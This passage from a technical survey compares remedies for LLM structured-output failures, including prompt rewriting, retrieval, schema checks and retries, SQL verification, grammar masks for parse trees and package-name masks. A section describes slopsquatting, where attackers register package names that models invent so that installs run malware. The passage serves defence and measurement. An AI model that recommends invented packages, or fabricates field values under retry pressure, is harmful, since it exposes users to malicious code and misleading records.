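| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero with the short prompt because they put every record inside a code fence, the pair of markers that chat models use to set off code. The rewritten prompts forbade fences, which raised both models' scores but didn't make their answers more accurate. With the short prompt, 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were already right, slightly more than after the rewriting. Removing the fences with a line of code might have worked just as well.

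The short prompt given to Llama for harder problems suggested LaTeX, a notation for mathematics that uses backslashes, and a misplaced backslash makes JSON invalid. AloLab's new prompt asked for plain text instead, such as `sqrt(5)`. Validity rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and usable answers rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. Usable answers rose by a larger factor than validity, so the new prompt must also have improved the answers themselves or made them easier to match.

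The method needs a strong model to do the rewriting. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced Sonnet, Llama's average fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Five runs took 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model, but a developer only has to make them once. Both problem sets are mathematical, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for extraction.

### Retrieving names and solved cases

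A prompt cannot hold every permitted name if there are thousands of them. With retrieval, a search program finds the names most relevant to the request and puts only those in the prompt.

In *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) describe an early example from the software company ServiceNow, a system that turns a request in English into a workflow, or series of automated steps. They report that retrieval significantly reduced hallucination and helped the model with kinds of workflow outside its training data. A small, well-trained retriever also let them use a smaller language model without losing performance.

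*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes such a system in more detail. Customers can add their own steps, so the available names differ between installations, and no model can learn them all in training. The retriever first finds candidate steps for an outline of the workflow. For each step, it then looks up the tables, columns and values that the step needs. If a request begins "Every time a user becomes inactive", it finds the table `sys_user`, the column `active` and the value `false`. A workflow with N steps takes at most N + 1 calls to the language model, one for the outline and one for each step that needs inputs.

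Databases have the same problem. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results showing that OpenAI's o1-preview was 91.2% accurate on an academic benchmark but 21.3% accurate on one with real company databases, which can have thousands of columns. They also cite a test at the drug company Bayer, where GPT-4 answered 8.3% of 60 questions correctly with the schema alone. It answered half correctly with a narrowed schema, and 78.3% with a document explaining the data. A shorter list of names therefore helps, but the model also needs an explanation of what the names mean.

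Retrieval can fail by leaving out a name that the model needs. Suppose a workflow needs ten names and a retriever finds each with probability 0.95. If the misses are independent, all ten names reach the prompt only 60% of the time. Otherwise, the model must guess the missing names, and an engine that permits only the retrieved names would force it to choose a wrong one.

Developers can retrieve solved cases in the same way, so that the prompt contains examples chosen for the current question instead of a fixed set. This is called dynamic few-shot prompting. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) applies it to database questions.

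### Why one validity rate misleads

Verma's study gives the most detailed account of how prompted output fails. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps, first listing the entities, then gathering facts about them and finally writing an answer. The prompt contained a schema for each step. A program checked every output with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, and allowed up to three retries.

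| Failure | Outputs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the record | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Other | 18 | 1.6% |

The prompt forbade code fences, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used them in all 475 of its first attempts. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs, 48.0% passed the schema check. The rest had a second fault, usually text that was too long, which the fence had hidden.

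Of the 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed, but Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the failure rate was 9.3%. Separate rates for each model are more useful, but models with similar rates can still differ in important ways. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each failed on between 13.6% and 16.0% of attempts. GPT-4o-mini's most common fault was a badly formed identifier, Sonnet's was text over the limit, and GPT-4o's was a copy of the schema.

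Each of these faults needs a different repair. Sonnet exceeded the length limits only slightly, by an average of 15% in the answer field. When Verma checked the same 178 outputs against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. If the program that reads the output can accept longer text, raising the limits is easier than changing the model's behavior.

An identifier can be faithful but invalid. Verma's schema required identifiers to start with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. The model could have written `building_888_7th_avenue`, but its instructions didn't call for a prefix. If models choose their own fixes for such names, two records about the same building may get different identifiers.

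Hidden faults can also make a better prompt look worse. When Verma gave Haiku a prompt with examples of right and wrong formatting, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% with the original prompt to 25.0%. Recorded length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. But when those hidden behind fences are counted too, the rate barely changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%, so the new prompt had not made the text longer.

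### What a retry repairs and what it costs

Of the 2,896 first attempts at a step in Verma's study, 75.7% were valid. Later attempts repaired 679 of the 704 failures, and 948 of the 973 runs completed all three steps. A run needs at least three attempts, and the average was 4.22 per completed run, ranging from about 3.1 for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 to 9.36 for Haiku. Retries also have longer prompts, because the program sends back the failed output with the error message.

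Retries failed to repair 24 of Haiku's steps, all of which had a field over its length limit on all four attempts. When the output was wrapped in a code fence, the error message reported only that the text was not valid JSON, so in most of these steps Haiku received just one message about the length before the attempts ran out. Across all models, 32% of the error messages had this flaw. Verma suggests removing the fence before checking the record, so that the first message reports the real fault, but did not test this.

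An outside error message gives the model new information about which field is wrong and which rule it breaks. A model reviewing its own work unaided has only the text and the knowledge that produced the error. Verma cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that self-correction without an outside signal does not reliably improve reasoning.

Verma always included the error message, so its effect cannot be separated from that of simply retrying. Haiku's results still suggest that the message helped, because about half of its second attempts were valid. Haiku ran at temperature 0, where repeating a request usually gives almost the same output, so a plain retry would probably have produced another fence. But GPT-4o-mini broke the same identifier rule three times in a row, even though each message gave the required pattern.

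*The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that retries also don't correct a wrong value that passes the check. They may encourage the model to invent values. In Usman's test with the untranscribed call, Claude Opus 4.8 reported insufficient data instead of filling in the required fields. A retry loop would reject that honest answer and ask the model for a customer sentiment. Verma did not check whether the repaired records were correct, so this risk remains unmeasured.

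### Errors that a format check accepts

The choice of format affects how many errors a parser can catch. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured ones. They call an error silent if the output parses but does not match the order. The results below are for Qwen3.5-0.8B with four formats, as percentages of 1,357 human-written orders.

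| Format | Correct | Silent error | Does not parse | Order refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Nested brackets | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Symbols: `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Words: `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The word format produced less than a third as many silent errors as JSON, although JSON had the highest parse rate and the word format's was poor. Counting refusals, a program could detect 64% of the word format's failures, compared with 19% of JSON's.

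Much of the word format's gain came from negation. If a customer asks for no onions, the word format uses the customer's own phrase, while the others translate it into a special construct. With nested brackets, the model silently got negation wrong in 2.0% of orders, compared with 0.2% for the word format. Brevity does not explain the overall gain, because the word and symbol formats are almost equally long. A larger model may translate phrases like "no onions" more reliably, so these results apply mainly to small parsers with a narrow task.

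### Asking for a quotation

A developer can check a value in a record by requiring the model to quote the words that support it. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the document and that the value appears in the quotation. If the model records a total of $130 but the invoice says "Total due: $120", the check will fail because no quotation from the invoice will contain the number 130.

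There is indirect evidence that this could work. When GPT-5.5 had no transcript of a customer call, it invented a sentiment every time but never a quotation. However, none of the extraction studies described here measured how many errors the check catches.

Checking that the model's quotations appear in the source text doesn't catch every error. The model may quote a real number but put it in the wrong field, such as the total before tax in the field for the final total. It may also skip an item, which leaves no quotation to check. Values the model must calculate or judge may not appear in the text. A strict comparison also rejects harmless changes, such as a date in a different format, unless the program converts both versions to the same form.

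Another check compares a record's reasoning with its answer, but it seems to catch few errors. In the mathematics tests, Galeone and colleagues searched the reasoning in failed records for the correct answer and found it in 15% to 21% of them, though in most cases the number had only come up in passing. Based on the reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash classified just 1.5% to 1.8% of the failures as cases where the reasoning reached the right answer but the record contained a wrong one.

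### Running the query

A database query allows a stronger test, because a program can run it. Mishra and colleagues check the names in a query before running it, by comparing them with a stored copy of the live database's schema. This identifies the exact name that is wrong without querying the database. In their test, selecting the relevant tables and then checking the names cut failed queries from 25 to 13 out of 500, but another 174 ran and returned the wrong result.

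Running a query catches few mistakes if the model already uses real table and column names. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of CodeS, a model trained to write SQL. On BIRD, 658 of its 667 wrong queries ran without an error, as did 168 of 170 on Spider, another standard benchmark. In one of their examples, a user asks for students without friends, and the query returns students with friends.

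Some systems also treat an empty result as suspicious. This catches queries that filter on a value the database doesn't contain, such as a search for rabbits in a table of cats and dogs. But an empty result can be correct, and most wrong queries return something.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues had models abstain when two answers disagreed, which gives a rough idea of how well this check works. Based on the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%. The check therefore removed roughly two thirds of the errors, but also about one in seven correct answers.

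Those questions tested the model's memory, and the rate may be lower for documents and databases. A model that misunderstands a column name will probably misunderstand it every time, so its answers will agree and still be wrong.

Another approach, which programmers call metamorphic testing, is to change the question and check that the answer changes or stays the same as it should. For example, a program that calculates sines must give the same result for x and π − x, which can be checked without knowing the correct value. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find factual errors without consulting an outside source.

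*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, which applies metamorphic testing to database queries in two stages. In the first stage, the model lists the tables and columns that the question needs, and SQLHD applies up to eight kinds of change to the question or the schema. Replacing "older than" with a synonym, for instance, should not change the list. In the second stage, the model writes the query, and SQLHD tests its logic with nine more kinds of change, such as swapping the highest value for the lowest. SQLHD treats any unexpected result as a sign of hallucination.

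SQLHD's F1 ranged from 69.4% to 82.8%, better than asking the model to judge its own queries. F1 combines the share of wrong queries that SQLHD flags with the share of its flags that are right. An F1 of 80% could mean that both shares are 80%, or that every flag is right but a third of the wrong queries are missed. The method needs several extra model calls for each question. It will also miss a misunderstanding that persists through all the changes, such as always taking the list price for the sale price, because the queries will still be consistent with each other.

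### Asking a model to judge the query

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for detectors from 2,018 queries, which experts had marked as right or wrong. The language models they tested classified an average of 75.2% correctly. That is too low for an automatic filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong, and a detector correctly classifies 75% of the wrong queries and 75% of the right ones. It will flag 75 wrong queries and 225 right ones, so three out of four flags will be false alarms.

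Such a detector is more useful for choosing which queries a person should check. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for errors in the reference answers of Spider and BIRD, then checked its findings by hand. They confirmed 16 errors in Spider and 106 in BIRD, which is 6.9% of BIRD's development set.

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) give the judging model more information. In their first method, a model that has not seen the user's question translates the query back into English. Another model compares the translation with the question and rates the match from 1 to 5. For the query about students without friends, the translation would ask for students with friends, and the mismatch would be easy to see.

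Their second method works like a unit test. A model generates a small database and uses it to answer the user's question. The software then runs the query on the same database and compares the result with the model's answer. The generated data can include awkward cases, such as duplicates and missing values, that a random sample of real rows might lack.

Alrashed and colleagues use these methods to let the system decline to answer when a query looks doubtful. The methods flagged 64% of the errors from a state-of-the-art query generator. With the explanatory document in the prompt, the models in Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test answered about 68% of questions correctly. If a detector caught 64% of their wrong answers and rejected no right ones, about one in seven of the answers that users saw would still be wrong.

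Both methods depend on the model interpreting the data correctly. In the retail database, the models wrongly added up daily stock levels. A back-translation such as "total stock of each product" seems to match a question about current stock, and the invented database might contain the same error.

Detection rates for queries are also uncertain because the benchmarks contain errors. Alrashed and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the query generator's apparent failures came from flawed reference answers. A detector can therefore lose points for accepting a correct query.

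## How do the remedies compare on the same task?

In parsing, fine-tuning improves the trees far more than any other remedy, but a fine-tuned model still writes some invalid trees unless a mask blocks them. When models recommend software packages, only masking has reduced invented names to zero, though a real name can still belong to the wrong package or to malware. These two tasks offer the most direct comparisons, but no study has tried every remedy on the same model and inputs.

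### Parsing with examples and with training

Bai and colleagues ran most of the remedies on the same six test sets in a parsing study first posted in 2023 and later extended to newer models. The table shows the share of invalid trees for two of the models they tested.

| Text | Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | Qwen2.5-72B, five examples | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 41.6% | 30.5% | 0.5% |
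| Dialogue | 30.9% | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| Reviews | 27.8% | 18.9% | 4.6% |
| Forum posts | 43.3% | 38.7% | 9.2% |
| Literature | 51.1% | 50.8% | 16.1% |
| Law | 50.4% | 44.5% | 16.2% |

The fine-tuned model is about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, so its lower rates of invalid trees must come from training, not size. It was trained only on news, and about one in six of the trees it produced for legal and literary text was invalid. The five worked examples helped with news and reviews but made almost no difference for literature. The researchers replaced every punctuation mark with a special symbol because punctuation often led to invalid trees in early tests. All these rates might have been higher without that change.

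Among the fine-tuned model's invalid trees on unfamiliar kinds of text, 35% had several words in one leaf and 32% had an empty leaf. In most of the others, the brackets were unmatched or the model wrote no tree at all. A program that only counts brackets would therefore miss about two thirds of the invalid trees.

### Annotated mistakes and checker models

Bai and colleagues developed two remedies of their own. One adds four wrong trees to the prompt, each with a note explaining the mistake. One tree, for example, has an empty leaf where "Asia" belongs, with the note "The constituent (NNP) lacks a word." Another has "situated" instead of "located", with a note that the word is not in the input. The researchers wrote eight such examples in about 40 minutes, and other sets of four worked about equally well.

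The other remedy uses three models. A parser writes a tree, one checker looks for structural faults, and another compares the tree's words with those in the sentence. The parser then uses both reports to revise its tree. For fine-tuned parsers, the researchers also trained the checkers on trees they had deliberately damaged by breaking a format rule or replacing a word with a synonym.

They applied both remedies to Qwen2.5-72B, which they also fine-tuned. They did not try annotated mistakes on the fine-tuned model. The next table gives F1 scores, with invalid trees counted as zero.

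| Method | News | Law | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| Annotated mistakes | 60.4 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Checkers | 62.1 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Five examples | 62.1 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| Five examples and annotated mistakes | 65.8 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| Five examples and checkers | 67.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Fine-tuning and checkers | 96.3 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
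| Chart parser, for comparison | 95.7 | 92.1 | 88.6 |

Checkers alone helped about as much as five examples, and the two together helped more than either. Compared with five examples, fine-tuning raised the average by about 27 points, while adding the checkers raised it by only four. After fine-tuning, the checkers barely changed the score on news but added 2.7 points on legal text, where there were more errors to correct. The chart parser still had the highest average.

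The paper overstates the gains for GPT-4. The baseline average covers only the five unfamiliar kinds of text, while the averages for the two remedies also include news, on which GPT-4 does best. The table compares the reported gains with gains recalculated from all six kinds of text.

| Remedy for GPT-4 | Printed gain | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated mistakes, no examples | 3.6 | 2.1 |
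| Checkers, no examples | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Annotated mistakes, five examples | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Checkers, five examples | 5.5 | 4.2 |

The corrected gains are similar to Qwen's, and the checkers still help more than the annotated mistakes. The checkers also use more compute, because they need several extra model calls per sentence, while the annotated mistakes only make the prompt longer. Using both together brought no significant further improvement.

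The checkers are also not an obvious choice for this job, because a short program can find the same faults without making mistakes. Bai and colleagues did not compare the two. They acknowledge that both of their remedies are poor at finding wrong labels, the kind of error for which a model's judgment would be more useful.

### A grammar that contains the sentence

Masking can also enforce the words of the sentence. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* does this for parse trees with a grammar that keeps two counts, the number of words written so far and the number of open brackets. For "Singapore is located in Asia", some of the steps would be:

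```
(S (NP (NNP              0 words, 3 open    next: "Singapore" or a new bracket
(S (NP (NNP Singapore    1 word,  3 open    next: ")" or "is"
... (NP (NNP Asia        5 words, 6 open    next: ")"
the finished tree        5 words, 0 open    next: the end marker
```

The model can choose the labels and where brackets open and close, but it has to write the words in order. A bracket must contain a word or another bracket, so the tree has no empty leaves. After the last word, the model can only close brackets. It can stop only when it has written every word and closed every bracket.

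In the second line, the grammar also allows "is" inside the same bracket as "Singapore". It therefore permits several words in one leaf, which is the most common fault in the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's invalid trees. This means the two studies' validity rates are not directly comparable.

The paper also tested a simpler grammar that enforced brackets and labels but used a placeholder for every word, so it could not enforce the right number of words in the tree. The models had eight worked examples and no fine-tuning. Each cell gives F1, then the share of valid trees.

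| Model | No mask | Brackets and labels | Brackets, labels and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.1 (54.3%) | 34.7 (65.9%) | 45.8 (100%) |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.8 (69.4%) | 45.4 (80.3%) | 53.4 (100%) |
| LLaMA-33B | 42.9 (64.2%) | 47.1 (72.3%) | 54.6 (100%) |

The full grammar made every tree valid and added only 4 milliseconds per token, while LLaMA-7B itself took 54. A mask can ensure that the words in a tree are right, but the model still has to work out which of them belong together. F1 reached only 54.6 with the largest model, even though the test included only sentences whose correct trees had fewer than 64 tokens. The models did badly on longer sentences with or without a mask. Chart parsers score above 95 on the full test set.

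Both studies tested LLaMA-7B, so the remedies can be roughly compared on news text. The model scored 8.8 with five examples on all sentences, 45.8 with eight examples and the full grammar on short sentences, and 95.3 after fine-tuning on all sentences. Testing only on short sentences favours the model using the grammar, so the advantage of fine-tuning over it is probably even larger than the difference between their scores.

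The obvious combination to try is a fine-tuned model with a mask that enforces the full grammar. On legal text, the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 84.9 on all sentences and 90.7 on those where it produced a valid tree, compared with 92.1 for the chart parser. Invalid trees seem to account for most of the gap, although the sentences with valid trees may also be easier. Bai and colleagues did not try a mask on their fine-tuned parsers, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close.

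### Fewer bracket errors, more missing words

An incomplete grammar can replace one kind of error with another. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) used the method from an earlier section in which a hosted model writes a free draft and a small local model, here LLaMA-2-7B, rewrites it under a mask. The grammar required balanced brackets and legal labels but not the words of the sentence. The test covered the shortest quarter of the standard news sentences, and the table gives the share of trees before and after the rewrite.

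| Model that wrote the draft | Unbalanced brackets | Missing words | Valid trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.2% → 2.6% | 2.3% → 6.0% | 86.0% → 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.4% → 1.9% | 2.3% → 16.2% | 76.9% → 81.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.4% → 3.8% | 30.2% → 29.8% | 62.6% → 68.7% |

With drafts from the two GPT models, most bracket errors disappeared, but the small model dropped words more often. The share of valid trees still rose for all three, partly because the mask removed every illegal label. The F1 of GPT-4's valid trees hardly changed, going from 71.9 before the rewrite to 71.5 after it. The remaining bracket errors may come from trees that reached a length limit, since the grammar does not allow such errors.

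Geng and colleagues know that the full grammar gives 100% valid trees. They used the simpler one because it is easier to write and developers may therefore prefer it in practice. The results suggest that the full grammar is worth the extra work, because an ordinary bracket check cannot detect a missing word.

### Invented packages and how attackers use them

Much software depends on packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. If a model writes `pip install` followed by an invented name, the command normally fails. But anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker can register the invented name first.

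*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of models recommending software packages that do not exist. In it, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, the share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

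An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, notes which of the suggested packages don't exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. When a model later suggests that name to someone else, the install command works and can run the attacker's code on that person's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

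The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names in the Spracklen study recurred across multiple queries. Socket, a software security company, reports from the same study that only 13% of the invented names were simple off-by-one typos, so a filter for misspelled names would miss most of them.

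An earlier experiment showed that people do install such packages. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting a nonexistent package, `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems rather than from developers who followed a model's advice.

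A simple check is to look up each name in the registry, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that this fails once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore add a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry data. Half of the names their system flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have accepted them. The exact proportion depends on the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier decides which registered packages count as suspicious.

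### Package names in 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study in April 2026 with the original questions and five newer models. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared among these models. The rates are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024. They could be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data.

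All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one could reach users of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

Churilov accidentally left a list of the shared names online for about six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing names leads people to register them. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test could only have detected a large one. By November 2026, about 1% of the invented names had been registered, among both the published and the unpublished ones. At least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

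Small differences in counting can change these rates considerably. In an earlier version of the study, Churilov counted some correct import statements as invented, because a package and the module inside it can have different names. Correcting this and a few other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### What reduces invented package names?

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names much more than retrieval or self-checking did, but it damaged the models' general programming ability. In self-checking, the model reviews its answer and rewrites it if necessary. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the original study's results alongside those of its own masking method. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

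| Remedy | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | – |
| Self-checking | – | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Masking | 0% | 0% |

In Liu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning reduced one kind of error but made another more common. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow the output format required for the study's main test, so they had to be left out of it.

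More selective training may avoid this damage. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) repeatedly varies its prompts to provoke new invented names, then trains the model to suppress them without changing the neighbouring tokens. It reports 88% fewer invented names with no loss on programming benchmarks. The training checks names against the registry, so an attacker who registers an invented name in advance could get it treated as correct.

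PackMonitor uses a mask only where the model writes package names after `pip install` in a code block. An automaton built from the 706,618 names on PyPI determines which tokens can come next. Building it takes about four seconds, but a stored copy loads in less than a tenth of a second.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used another model to generate requests likely to elicit invented package names. The next table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

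| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-checking | Retrieval and self-checking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

With retrieval and self-checking together, CodeLlama's rate of invented package names was 1.3%, but it recommended only 231 packages, compared with 1,004 without any remedy. The low rate may partly reflect this drop, because a model can lower it by making fewer suggestions.

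Masking made responses 7% to 28% slower, which added at most 0.6 seconds on average. Retrieval made them 10% to 70% slower, self-checking 5% to 94%, and the two together 32% to 165%.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the mask allows only names on the list and names are checked against the same list to see if they are real. The zeros don't show that the packages are suitable. For example, a model might start to write `google-protobuf`, which is not on the list. The mask would then make it finish with another registered name that starts the same way, when the correct package is `protobuf`. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. HumanEval scores were the same with and without the mask, but the benchmark's short functions rarely call for an install command, so the mask would seldom have been active.

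The list would also include malware already on PyPI. A company can replace the full registry with its own list of approved packages, which would protect it from malicious and lookalike packages as well as invented ones. The method has been shown to work only for `pip install` commands in chat answers. It has not been tested on import statements, files that list a project's packages, or coding agents.

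### Retrieval helps in some languages and harms in another

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compares training-free methods in four programming languages. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters recommended packages for 4,000 tasks. The table gives the share of package names that were invented, averaged across the models.

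| Language | Random sampling | Most probable token | Self-checking | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |

Retrieval cut the rate by almost half in Python and by about two thirds in Ruby and Rust, but raised it for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the search index or its settings caused the increase. The same set-up can lower the rate for one registry and raise it for another, so developers should test a retriever on each registry separately.

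Always choosing the most probable token worked about as well on average as self-checking and needed no extra model calls. Self-checking was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages but was less consistent for the other models. Its success therefore seems to depend on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes.

Even when a recommended package existed, it was often not useful. To estimate usefulness, the researchers checked whether each recommendation was the package the task was based on or one of those with the most similar descriptions. Only about 13% to 15% of recommendations met this test. The measure is rough, because a suitable package can have a very different description. By this measure, always choosing the most probable token gave the best balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones.

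The study also tested the remedies on prompts that already contained invented names. These prompts raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby the rate reached 81% to 95%. Retrieval and self-checking held up better than methods that only change how the model chooses tokens. The study did not test a mask with a list of real names.

Djire and colleagues also found that counting Python's built-in modules as inventions, because they are not on PyPI, can inflate invention rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. This does not affect Churilov's results, because none of the names that study counted as inventions was a built-in module.

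### The remedies side by side

Several important comparisons are missing. Nobody has tested masks, fine-tuning and checking on the same parser. The package studies compare masking with fine-tuning only by whether the package names exist, not by whether the packages are useful. They also test remedies on small models rather than the frontier models in Churilov's study. None of the studies in earlier sections compares a mask, a fine-tuned model and a retry loop at extracting records from the same long documents. The table therefore combines results from different tasks, including those in earlier sections.

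| | Masking | Fine-tuning | Prompts and retrieval | Checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | None, if the engine enforces every rule and the output is complete | Rare on familiar inputs | Less common, but varies greatly by model | Easy to detect, and retries repair most of it |
| Invented names | None, if the list is complete | Fewer | Usually fewer, sometimes more | A lookup finds them, unless someone has registered the name |
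| Unfaithful or wrong content | Can enforce copied words, but most other errors remain | Fewer errors with good training data | Somewhat fewer errors | Finds some errors and misses many |
| Data needed | A grammar, schema or list of names | Often thousands of examples, or a scoring program | A few examples, or a searchable list | A checking program or a second model |
| Access needed | Token probabilities, or the provider's own engine | Model weights, or a provider's training service | Text input only | Text output, and input for retries |
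| Cost per request | Usually small after the rules are compiled | Almost none after training | Longer prompts and a search | Extra model calls |
| New kinds of input | Form stays valid, but content may get worse | More errors of every kind | Depends on the examples and the search index | Format checks still work, but content checks may not |
| New format or names | New grammar or list | Often new training | New prompt or index | New checking rules |
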